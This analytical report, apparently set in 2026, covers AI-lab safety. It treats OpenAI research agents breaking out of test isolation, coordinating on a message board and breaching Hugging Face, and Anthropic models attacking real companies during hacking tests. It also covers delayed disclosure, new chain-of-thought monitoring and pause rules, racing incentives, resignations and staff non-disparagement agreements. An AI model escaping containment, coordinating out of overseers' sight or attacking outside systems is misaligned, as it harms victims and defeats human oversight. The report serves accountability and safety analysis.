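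The role of competitive pressure is less certain. Executives had cited the release schedule when two employees complained about poor monitoring. But an internal research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, so a launch date for it can't have been the reason for haste. Pressure to release other models may still have led OpenAI to give monitoring of its research tests a lower priority, though the published documents don't establish this.

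Other evidence suggests OpenAI's security had fallen behind its growth. Frenkel and colleagues report that independent researchers found flaws that let them see employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed computer code and users' conversations. The researchers said the company ignored them at first, while OpenAI said it had acted immediately. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security company, told the reporters that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". He is an outside expert who sells security services, so his explanation for the flaws is weaker evidence than the flaws are.

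Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave another explanation, writing that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Weak containment is more understandable if the company believed its models couldn't break through it, but by the end of June staff had direct evidence that they could.

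### Whether the fault lay in one company

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a miscommunication had given Anthropic's hacking tests open internet access in 141,006 runs. In three of those runs, models broke into real companies' systems. One model realised that its target was real and stopped, but the other two continued. One uploaded a malicious software package that was later downloaded 15 times.

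Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. That rate can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the companies set different tasks and Anthropic had left a way out open, so its models did not have to break out. For that reason Anthropic's containment was arguably worse than OpenAI's, whose agents overcame repeated attempts to contain them. Neither company noticed the attacks on outside companies while they were happening.

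Frenkel and colleagues report that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of models escaping their test environments and attacking other systems without the companies' knowledge. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has recorded dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

OpenAI was therefore not the only company to lower a model's safeguards for a hacking test and then fail to supervise it closely. thezvi argues that OpenAI is not uniquely bad at most of this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has criticised OpenAI since leaving it, told Frenkel and colleagues that "in some sense, this is an OpenAI-specific problem", citing poor security and sloppy training, but added that other companies were not much better.

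The Hugging Face breach still stands out for its scale and for the warnings that came before it. In the Anthropic cases, the company discovered an open connection after the fact. At OpenAI, people had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet weeks before the breach, and the tests continued. Better containment software alone would not fix how a company responds to such evidence.

Incident counts, such as OhmyNews' tally of escapes, are a poor way to rank the companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than a company that doesn't look. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the causes of the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers. A fair comparison would also need the number of tests each company ran, how long they lasted and how much of the record someone checked.

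### When the companies told those affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in the breach on 20 July, the day after the alert that led to its investigation. It took longer to report another incident. In June, its models gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

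Collins (2026), in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, reported another late disclosure that September, about agents that had taken over a German wiki's forum.

A company may have good reasons to delay disclosing an incident publicly. It needs time to work out what its models did, and describing a weakness can help other attackers exploit it before anyone has fixed it. But neither reason justifies a long delay in privately telling the affected organisation, which can search its own records and protect anyone whose data was at risk. That organisation may also hold evidence that the AI company needs.

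Representative Suhas Subramanyam told reporters that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. He wants to require companies to report incidents and containment failures. A useful rule would set separate deadlines for warning the victim, informing the government and telling the public, since each needs a different amount of detail.

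### What OpenAI changed

In August 2026 OpenAI announced stronger isolation for its research systems, tighter limits on internet access and more control over who can reach model weights. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra-class models, the requirement also covers all other tool use.

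The company also changed how it handles the most severe alerts. Responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June run continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop, whereas the new rule makes pausing the default. In July the agents took hours to organise the message board and days to break into Hugging Face, so a 30-minute limit would have been fast enough if the monitors had rated the early messages as severe.

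OpenAI is changing its training to address the cause of the behaviour. It is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and asking for help or stopping safely, and training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If this works, a model given an impossible exercise will report the fault instead of looking for a way round it. But a model may also learn to call a hard task impossible. OpenAI will need to include some tasks that look impossible but aren't, so that a model loses its reward if it gives up too early.

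Better security controls and better training are both necessary. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Better training can't guarantee good behaviour either, particularly in a test that requires the model to attack something.

The changes did not prevent another breach of network isolation, which led to OpenAI's pause on 20 September. The response was much quicker and broader than in June.

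### Nuclear safety and learning by release

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned after more than three years at the company and explained why in an October 2026 essay in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but said the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next".

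Robinson proposes learning from industries such as nuclear power, which plan slowly and use layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster. He argues that AI companies have far less redundancy, even though an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than a single meltdown. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

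Redundancy works best when the layers fail independently. Suppose a test environment has three barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if all three depend on the same software, and it fails once in 1,000 attempts, they will all fail together at least that often. OpenAI's technical report lists independent controls among its lessons from the breach.

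The comparison with nuclear power has limits, because an agent trying to finish a task may test one barrier after another for weaknesses, which a faulty valve does not do. In July the agents also shared what they found. Failure rates measured in ordinary use could therefore be far too low. This strengthens Robinson's case for wide safety margins, but it also makes it harder to calculate how wide they should be.

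OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

OpenAI calls the approach that Robinson criticises "iterative deployment". The case for it is that nobody can list every way a new kind of system might fail. By introducing a model to a small group first, a company can find faults that planning would have missed and correct them before going further. OpenAI's trial of its model for long-running tasks, for example, exposed failures that its tests had missed. Many safety rules in nuclear power and aviation also came from accidents.

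The main disagreement is over whether people will be able to recover from the first serious failure. If they will, gradual use is probably the quickest way to learn. If they might not, a company needs strong evidence of safety before it proceeds, as an operator does before starting a reactor.

The Hugging Face breach was recoverable, which helps the case for gradual learning. But it happened during testing, so a cautious public release would not have prevented it. Gradual learning also works only if somebody acts on small failures before the next step. OpenAI had such failures in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. It continued the work after the first two and had the tests running again within two days of the third.

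## How competitive pressure weakens safety work

When David Robinson left OpenAI, he complained that it hurried from one launch to the next. The leaders of frontier AI companies often call the technology dangerous themselves, but insiders usually say competition makes them hurry, because a company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to a faster rival.

### A race between two companies

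In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed mathematically how a race can push even careful teams into taking risks. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

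A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose company A has a capability of 0.8 and company B has 0.5. Both know this, and e is 0.5. A can set its safety level as high as 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. To beat that score, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so its AI would succeed less than 30 per cent of the time. If B lets A win, A succeeds 60 per cent of the time. B values A's success at half of its own, so this is worth as much to B as succeeding itself 30 per cent of the time. B therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety.

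If A raised its safety to 0.7, its score would fall to 0.1. B could then win with a safety level just under 0.4, and winning at that level is worth more to B than the 0.35 it would get from A's success. A therefore stays at 0.6 and accepts a 40 per cent chance of disaster, even though it is the stronger company and would rather be safe.

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability were 0.7, A's lead would shrink to 0.1, its safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent. With the original lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 would make the chance of disaster 70 per cent, while an enmity of 0.3 or less would let A take every precaution and still win.

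The result also depends on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, so its expected gain is seε/µ. But the team is also less safe in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), so the teams choose that level, or total safety if that figure is more than 1.

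Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1.5 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to cut its precautions. Public rankings of AI models may therefore add to the pressure. But knowing what precautions a rival takes could help, since companies can't keep an agreement on safety if neither can check on the other.

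### Where real companies differ

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with every release, so a company that falls behind with one can pull ahead with the next. Axios reported in February 2026 that, among businesses using the payment company Ramp, 79 per cent of Anthropic's customers also paid for OpenAI's products. The share of Ramp businesses paying for Anthropic had risen from 17 to 20 per cent in January, while OpenAI's share fell only from 37 to 36 per cent.

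Spending figures suggest fiercer competition. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models had grown from 24 to 40 per cent, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 27. These figures can be consistent with the earlier ones, because a customer can keep paying two companies while moving most of its money to one. A company that falls behind may therefore stay in the market but still lose a lot of revenue.

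Customers and courts can also make a company pay for its failures. Suppose releasing a model two months early earns an extra $200 million but raises the chance of a serious accident from 1 to 5 per cent. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the extra risk costs $400 million on average, so society is better off if the company waits. But if the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, through lost customers and lawsuits, the extra risk costs it $40 million on average, so it gains by releasing early.

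Liability can shift more of that cost to the company, but it has to be large enough to affect the company's decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework. One such fine would hardly affect the decision in this example.

The racing model fits better if people expect a single AI to settle the competition for good. Some people at Anthropic apparently expect this. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September 2026, said that colleagues spoke of an "endgame" and "crunch time", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Someone who expects a single AI to settle the competition can't count on a later chance to catch up, so falling behind looks much worse. The pressure may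 therefore be strongest among the people who take the stakes most seriously.

### Launch dates

When a launch date is fixed, any delay in testing becomes a problem for the whole company. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began, after the preparedness team squeezed its tests into a week. The timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI chose the date because of Google. The eight people who told the Financial Times about shorter testing in 2025 blamed the company's wish to keep pace with rivals, but they may not have helped set the schedule.

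Better evidence comes from the emails that Frenkel and colleagues read, in which OpenAI executives answered complaints about poor monitoring by citing the release schedule. They gave this reason before the Hugging Face attack, so it wasn't an excuse for the attack. But the emails don't show that OpenAI set the schedule in response to a rival, since a company may also set dates to please customers or investors.

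### Rewards for those who ship

A team that launches a product can take credit for it, but someone who prevents an accident often has nothing comparable to show, because the accident never happens. Staff could check every day how close they were to Nick Turley's goal of 5 per cent more daily ChatGPT users, and holding back a risky feature would probably have made that goal harder to reach. The goal shows what managers wanted, but not how OpenAI decided on pay or promotions.

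Shares give staff another reason to favour launches. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. Fortune counted this in his favour. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies, so it seems unlikely that he resigned to help a competitor.

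Most employees don't leave just before they receive shares, and those who stay gain if a successful launch raises the company's value. In the Right to Warn letter, more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. These incentives don't prove that any particular employee acted on them.

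Competitive pressure can grow as staff leave. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Nolan (2025). If the people most willing to delay a launch leave first, fewer people will oppose the next one, even if nobody who remains changes their mind. The figure is his own estimate, and staff also leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

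### Zoë Hitzig on advertising

Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI, where she worked on how the company built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She resigned in February 2026, the week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In her New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, she warned that advertising based on what users had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate those users in ways that nobody yet knows how to prevent. She wrote that she didn't consider advertising immoral and accepted that AI was expensive to run.

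OpenAI promised to label the ads clearly, keep them at the bottom of answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT wrote. Hitzig expected the first version to follow these rules but worried that later versions would not, because OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abandoned the votes and weakened privacy as it came to depend on advertising.

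OpenAI has already changed its mind once about advertising. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* reports that Sam Altman had called ads a "last resort" two years earlier, and that the company was losing billions of dollars every quarter. Selling ads doesn't in itself break OpenAI's rules about them, though. Hitzig's essay is a forecast by someone who understood the business, and outsiders can check it by comparing later ads with the original rules.

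She also proposed ways to relieve the pressure. Businesses that use AI to replace paid labour could pay a surcharge that subsidises free access for others. If OpenAI did sell ads, an independent board with binding powers could decide which conversations advertisers may use, or a trust could control the data on users' behalf. These measures address the problem she described better than another promise from OpenAI would, because they take the decision away from the company that earns the money.

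A stock-market listing brings a similar pressure. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026. The Decoder expected OpenAI's listing to increase the demand for fast revenue growth. But investors don't always punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose in November when the newly listed company said it would delay training its next model. That suggests investors will accept a short delay, but not necessarily a long one.

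### Mrinank Sharma on values

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, after two years studying why models flatter people and developing defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that within the company "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

News reports often mention Sharma alongside Hitzig, but in his letter he didn't name competition, money or any decision he thought wrong. The pressures he mentioned could have included rivals' launches, but he may equally have meant the ordinary difficulty of living up to one's principles, which he had also seen in himself and in society. He also praised his colleagues' integrity. He had written about the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability inside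 Anthropic, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing them. Without those documents, his letter is weak evidence that competition harmed Anthropic's safety work.

### Jacob Coxon and the less careful rival

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, after three years of pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people within a day or so. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

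Two Anthropic employees replied in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also wrote that current models pose no such threat and that the company was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, agreed that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he was writing in a personal capacity. The replies confirm that some senior staff hold these fears, but not that Anthropic skipped any safety work.

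Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, an admission that makes him more believable but limits his evidence. He was worried about what would happen later, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and had seen only an attitude that could lead it to cut corners.

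The argument that Coxon attributes to Anthropic can be right. Suppose a careless company has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 20 per cent. But if its entry makes both companies hurry, raising the careful company's risk to 20 per cent and the careless one's to 40, the overall risk is 30 per cent again and joining has gained nothing. Anthropic can observe its own precautions fairly well, but it can't easily tell how much its success makes OpenAI hurry.

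### The frominside.ai interviews

After Coxon resigned, the nonprofit Palisade Research began publishing video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The first 12 of 22 appeared on frominside.ai. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put them at 10 per cent or more, which he called absurdly high.

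These forecasts don't establish that competition weakened anyone's safety work. The interviews are more useful for explaining why people who fear a technology keep working on it. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

Nanda's reason resembles the company's argument about a careless rival. It is more persuasive coming from an individual safety researcher, who can improve a test without making the model more capable, than from a company, which has to build powerful models to compete. But a researcher's work can also help a company launch sooner by solving the problem that was delaying the launch.

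Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and safety staff are over-represented. According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because the company pays her.

Respondents to a broader AI Impacts survey in December 2024 gave a median estimate of 10 per cent, and a mean of 18 per cent, for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That is close to Nanda's figure. The survey had 1,489 respondents, but they were only about a tenth of the people approached, and those who worry most may have been more likely to reply.

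### Rules that refer to rivals

Competition's influence is easier to see when a company writes it into its rules. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

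OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If a rival's model already gives clear instructions for an attack, a refusal from OpenAI's model may stop few attackers. The argument makes much less sense for a model that might escape its developer's control, because such a model would be dangerous even if another company already had one.

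The condition that OpenAI must remain more protective would also stop two companies that both followed it from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since neither could go below the other. A third company without such a rule could still lead both to lower theirs. If its safeguards blocked 60 per cent of dangerous requests, the other two could go from blocking 95 per cent to 61 per cent and still be more protective. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the risk might prevent this, but the companies themselves would judge whether they met it.

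Stelling and colleagues studied 12 companies' frameworks and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. They warned that standards could weaken collectively, and found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The frameworks scored between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. The scores cover what was promised on paper, so companies' actual practice may be better or worse.

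Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it changed its own framework in February 2026. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the change as abandoning a unilateral commitment. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

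Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts almost exactly this, since the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The change may still be justified, because a pledge to stop alone may do little good if a careless rival takes over, and a company that never intended to keep such a pledge is more honest without it. But the old pledge was meant for times when stopping would be hard. A company is most likely to lack a significant lead when competition is strongest, which is also when outsiders would most want it to stop.

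### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped or delayed important work that year.

| Company | When | What it stopped or delayed | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Changes to its training environments, for about a month | Its checks had fallen behind the number of new environments |
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | New safety requirements after the Hugging Face attack |
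| Anthropic | August | Some hacking tests and riskier training environments | Its models had broken into outside systems |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had broken through its network isolation |
| Anthropic | From 30 November | Training of its next model, for at least six weeks | No particular incident, according to Dario Amodei |

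These pauses are good evidence that companies still have a choice under competition. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic announced its November delay nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. In September, Huamani reported that Anthropic had said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

But most of the pauses followed a failure. Companies may let competition weaken their precautions until an accident makes the danger obvious, and then be more careful for a while. Slowing down is also less of a disadvantage when a rival does the same, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in August. Anthropic's November delay is the strongest counter-example, since by Amodei's account no incident prompted it, though caution may also have helped the company's reputation.

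### Calls for a common slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed, SMARTmania reported. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Amodei's essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Bringing in evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

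The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits for the industry.

A shared limit can help even companies that distrust each other. If A and B in the earlier example both agreed to take every precaution, A would still win because it is more capable. Its safety level, and so its expected value, would rise from 0.6 to 1, and B's expected value would rise from 0.3 to 0.5. But if A kept the agreement, B could cheat and win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.7, which would raise its expected value to almost 0.7. Each company would therefore need a way to check that the other was complying.

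According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that companies overestimate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop without waiting for an agreement. The pauses of 2026 support his view for stops lasting weeks, but they don't show whether a company could stop for a year and keep its researchers and investors.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejects a slowdown. He has a financial interest in the race continuing, since Nvidia sells the chips that developers need, but that doesn't make his objection wrong. The Trump administration, which wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, also rejects a slowdown. In late September the Associated Press reported that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

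The racing model partly supports the objection. If only American companies slowed down, their lead would shrink, and a smaller lead would give them a reason to take fewer precautions later. This assumes that a Chinese rival is close behind and would refuse to join an agreement. It also assumes that, if the American companies didn't slow down, they would use the time their larger lead gave them for safety work, which isn't guaranteed.

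### Cause or excuse

Executives have an incentive to blame competition for decisions they would have made anyway. If competition does cause companies to rush safety work, that work should improve when the pressure eases. For example, testing should take longer when a company has a clear lead or after its main rival announces a delay. Independent evaluators could look for this pattern if they had records of planned launch dates and the reason for each change.

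Competitive pressure is also a poor explanation for skipping a step that would have taken little time, such as running OpenAI's existing chain-of-thought monitors on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Fear of a rival can also be sincere but exaggerated. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. In the two-company example, if A believed its lead was 0.1 when it was actually 0.3, it would cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2, doubling the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent. The decision-makers would feel real pressure, but better knowledge of the rival would remove most of it.

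A company that feels trapped in a race should also want rules that bind everyone, itself included. Unlike the rest of the industry, Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The size of the donation suggests that the company isn't citing the race only as an excuse.

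A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would instead limit government oversight. According to Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one court in Washington. It would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

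Wiblin is a critic who wants more people to hold AI companies to account, and these conditions have a possible defence. TNW reports that in June 2026 the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, so Anthropic could reasonably want a court to check such orders. That would explain why the draft requires a judge, but not why the judge could stop a company for only 45 days at a time, or why states would lose the power to demand incident reports. If Anthropic wants governments to relieve it of competitive pressure, they must be able to stop its rivals, which would be very hard under this draft.

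## Staff kept from speaking

Where a company doesn't have to report its own failures, outsiders depend on its staff to do so. Only staff saw the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May 2026, or knew at the time that the tests of GPT-4o had to fit into a week. Anything that keeps staff quiet is therefore itself a safety problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists whistleblower protection, along with outside evaluation and public disclosure, as a key way to make the industry more transparent.

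### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. People who signed could not criticise the company even on the basis of public facts, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. They also could not tell anyone the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the practice to 2017 and says more than 500 people may have signed.

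The secrecy made the other terms more effective. Staff deciding whether to sign could not learn from former colleagues what they had agreed to. When a former employee said nothing about OpenAI, the public could not tell whether that person was satisfied or bound by a contract.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. On 11 May he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that the shares he stood to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued them at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't sure yet what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could give his opinion but not reveal everything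 he knew.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day Altman wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and to release people already bound by one, unless the clause was mutual.

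Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements allowed OpenAI to take back shares. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions. He may not have read every clause, but his approval makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

OpenAI's apology and memo confirm that the agreements existed. Their effect on safety is harder to establish, because nobody knows what the people who signed would otherwise have said. Five signatories have disclosed that OpenAI released them from the agreements.

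Anthropic's standard severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

That same month, whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that the company's agreements illegally prevented staff from warning regulators. According to LawAI, their argument relied on an SEC rule against agreements that make no exception for reporting securities violations to the commission. The rule does much more for an employee who believes that a company has misled its investors than for one who believes that a model is dangerous.

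It isn't publicly known whether the SEC acted on the complaint. Five senators wrote to Altman in July, asking him to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that penalised staff for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote in August to ask how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities.

LawAI points out that the law that had allowed OpenAI's contracts stayed the same after the company changed them. In most places, another AI company could still ask its staff to sign something similar. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against whistleblowers, but an employee has to decide whether to speak before knowing how a court would rule.

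### A tool for tracing leaks

Staff who are free to criticise a company may still fear that it will find out who talked to a reporter. According to press accounts from February 2026, summarised by AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it compared them with the internal material to work out who had access to the leaked information.

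A hypothetical example shows why this could be effective. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and an article draws on three documents that 200, 150 and 60 of them could open. If those groups overlapped only at random, the chance that anyone besides the source could open all three would be about 7 per cent. In practice, members of the same team can usually open the same files, so the list of people with access to all three would be longer and would include colleagues who had never spoken to a reporter.

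OpenAI has legitimate reasons to trace leaks, since an employee could also pass its training methods or a model's weights to a rival. But a list of people with access doesn't show whether the person who talked sold a trade secret or reported a skipped test.

The account relies on a single anonymous source. AIWI's summary includes no reply from OpenAI and doesn't say whether the tool ever identified anybody. Even if it never worked, such a tool could discourage staff from speaking if they knew about it. Legal scholars questioned whether the tool was compatible with California labour law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called for more transparency.

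### Economic research that OpenAI held back

A company can also control which findings its own researchers publish. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing research on AI's negative economic effects. At least two researchers left, and one of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote that his team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

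AIWI calls this suppression, which is a stronger claim than saying a company became more guarded. Cunningham's statement is the best evidence because he gave his name and knew the team, but it doesn't identify a specific finding that OpenAI suppressed. Wired also obtained an internal memo by OpenAI's chief strategy officer, but AIWI's summary doesn't include the memo's contents or any reply from OpenAI to the claims.

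Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published study is accurate. If five out of ten studies find harm, and the company publishes only one of those along with the five that don't, readers will see harm in one study out of six.

Job losses are a different problem from dangerous models, but a company could filter its safety research in the same way. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish.

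### The four demands of the Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo's refusal helped bring together the group behind the Right to Warn letter, published on 4 June 2024. Its 13 signatories were 11 current and former OpenAI employees, six of them anonymous, and two current or former Google DeepMind employees. They warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling the public what they knew, and asked AI companies to make four commitments.

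One of the letter's requests was that companies stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely done this, but OpenAI made its promise before the letter appeared, so press coverage probably deserves more of the credit. Other companies have said less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether they have said that such agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety problems. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7 each, and Meta and xAI zero. A company that has disclosed no such protection scores zero even if it doesn't silence its staff.

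The signatories also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, with regulators and with an independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, opened in April 2024. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal process. Neither is a shared channel that also reaches regulators and an independent organisation, so companies have only partly met this demand.

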